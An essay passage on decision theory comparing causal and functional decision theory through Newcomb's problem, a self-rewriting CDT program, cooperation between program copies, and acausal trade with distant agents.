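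Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can learn something about acts from which dispositions are worth having. A follower of CDT would gladly commit herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but she would see no point in committing herself to give up smoking in the lesion problem. They infer that the two cases differ in a way that matters to the choice itself, and that refusing to smoke is therefore a bad analogy for one-boxing. This inference is only partly convincing, because although an early commitment can affect the forecast but not the lesion, the chooser can affect neither once the predictor has made the forecast.

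MacAskill thinks that FDT's defenders are mostly answering the question about dispositions, and that the best disposition depends on the facts. A parent would want her daughter to follow FDT in a world full of accurate predictors, and any other theory in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Nobody can calculate expected utilities all day, so the best procedure to build would probably be a messy set of rules of thumb. Yudkowsky and Soares expect predictors and copies to be common among AI systems, since programs are easier to copy and predict than brains. If they are right, engineers have a good reason to build agents that cooperate with their copies, whichever theory of rational action is correct.

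### How a follower of CDT would rewrite herself

A program that follows CDT and can edit its own code is both engineer and agent. Suppose it can rewrite itself at 7:00 and will face Newcomb's problem at noon. If a perfect predictor is going to read its code at 8:00, adopting a rule to take one box will cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, and the program will gain $999,000. If the predictor read the code at 6:00, nothing the program does at 7:00 can change what is in the box, and the same rule would cost it $1,000. Under CDT, the program should therefore adopt a split rule, taking one box if the predictor read its code after 7:00 and both boxes otherwise.

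Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes an agent of this kind, for which the moment of its own creation has "magical significance". A predictor that read the code at 6:00 might have foreseen the rewriting perfectly, but the rewritten program still takes both boxes in this situation, so the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. A program that never gets the chance to rewrite itself does no better. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), it would have chosen to stop following CDT and would regret having followed it, but it still takes both boxes.

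The same distinction applies to copies of the program. If engineers copy it at 8:00, the copy contains the new rule, and the two can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even after they lose contact. If the engineers made the copy at 6:00 and sent it out of reach, the 7:00 rewrite cannot change what the copy does. The rewritten program will defect against the copy, even if the copy has rewritten itself in the same way.

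Distant aliens who have never been in contact with us might work out at 8:00 what beings like us would do. If no signal from here can reach them, a change made here at 7:00 has no effect on their conclusion, even though it comes first. CDT therefore gives an agent no reason to turn itself into one that practises ECL or trades with regions beyond its reach, unless it thinks it may be inside a partner's simulation. A CDT agent could still program probes to go on cooperating with each other after they lose contact, because it would shape their code before they left.

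This matters for the hope that all advanced agents will eventually cooperate across the universe, whatever decision theory they start with. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an agent that starts with FDT would not want to abandon it, at least in fair problems. An agent that starts with CDT can become very good at dealing with predictors that examine it later, yet still refuse every deal that depends on its resemblance to an agent it could never have influenced.
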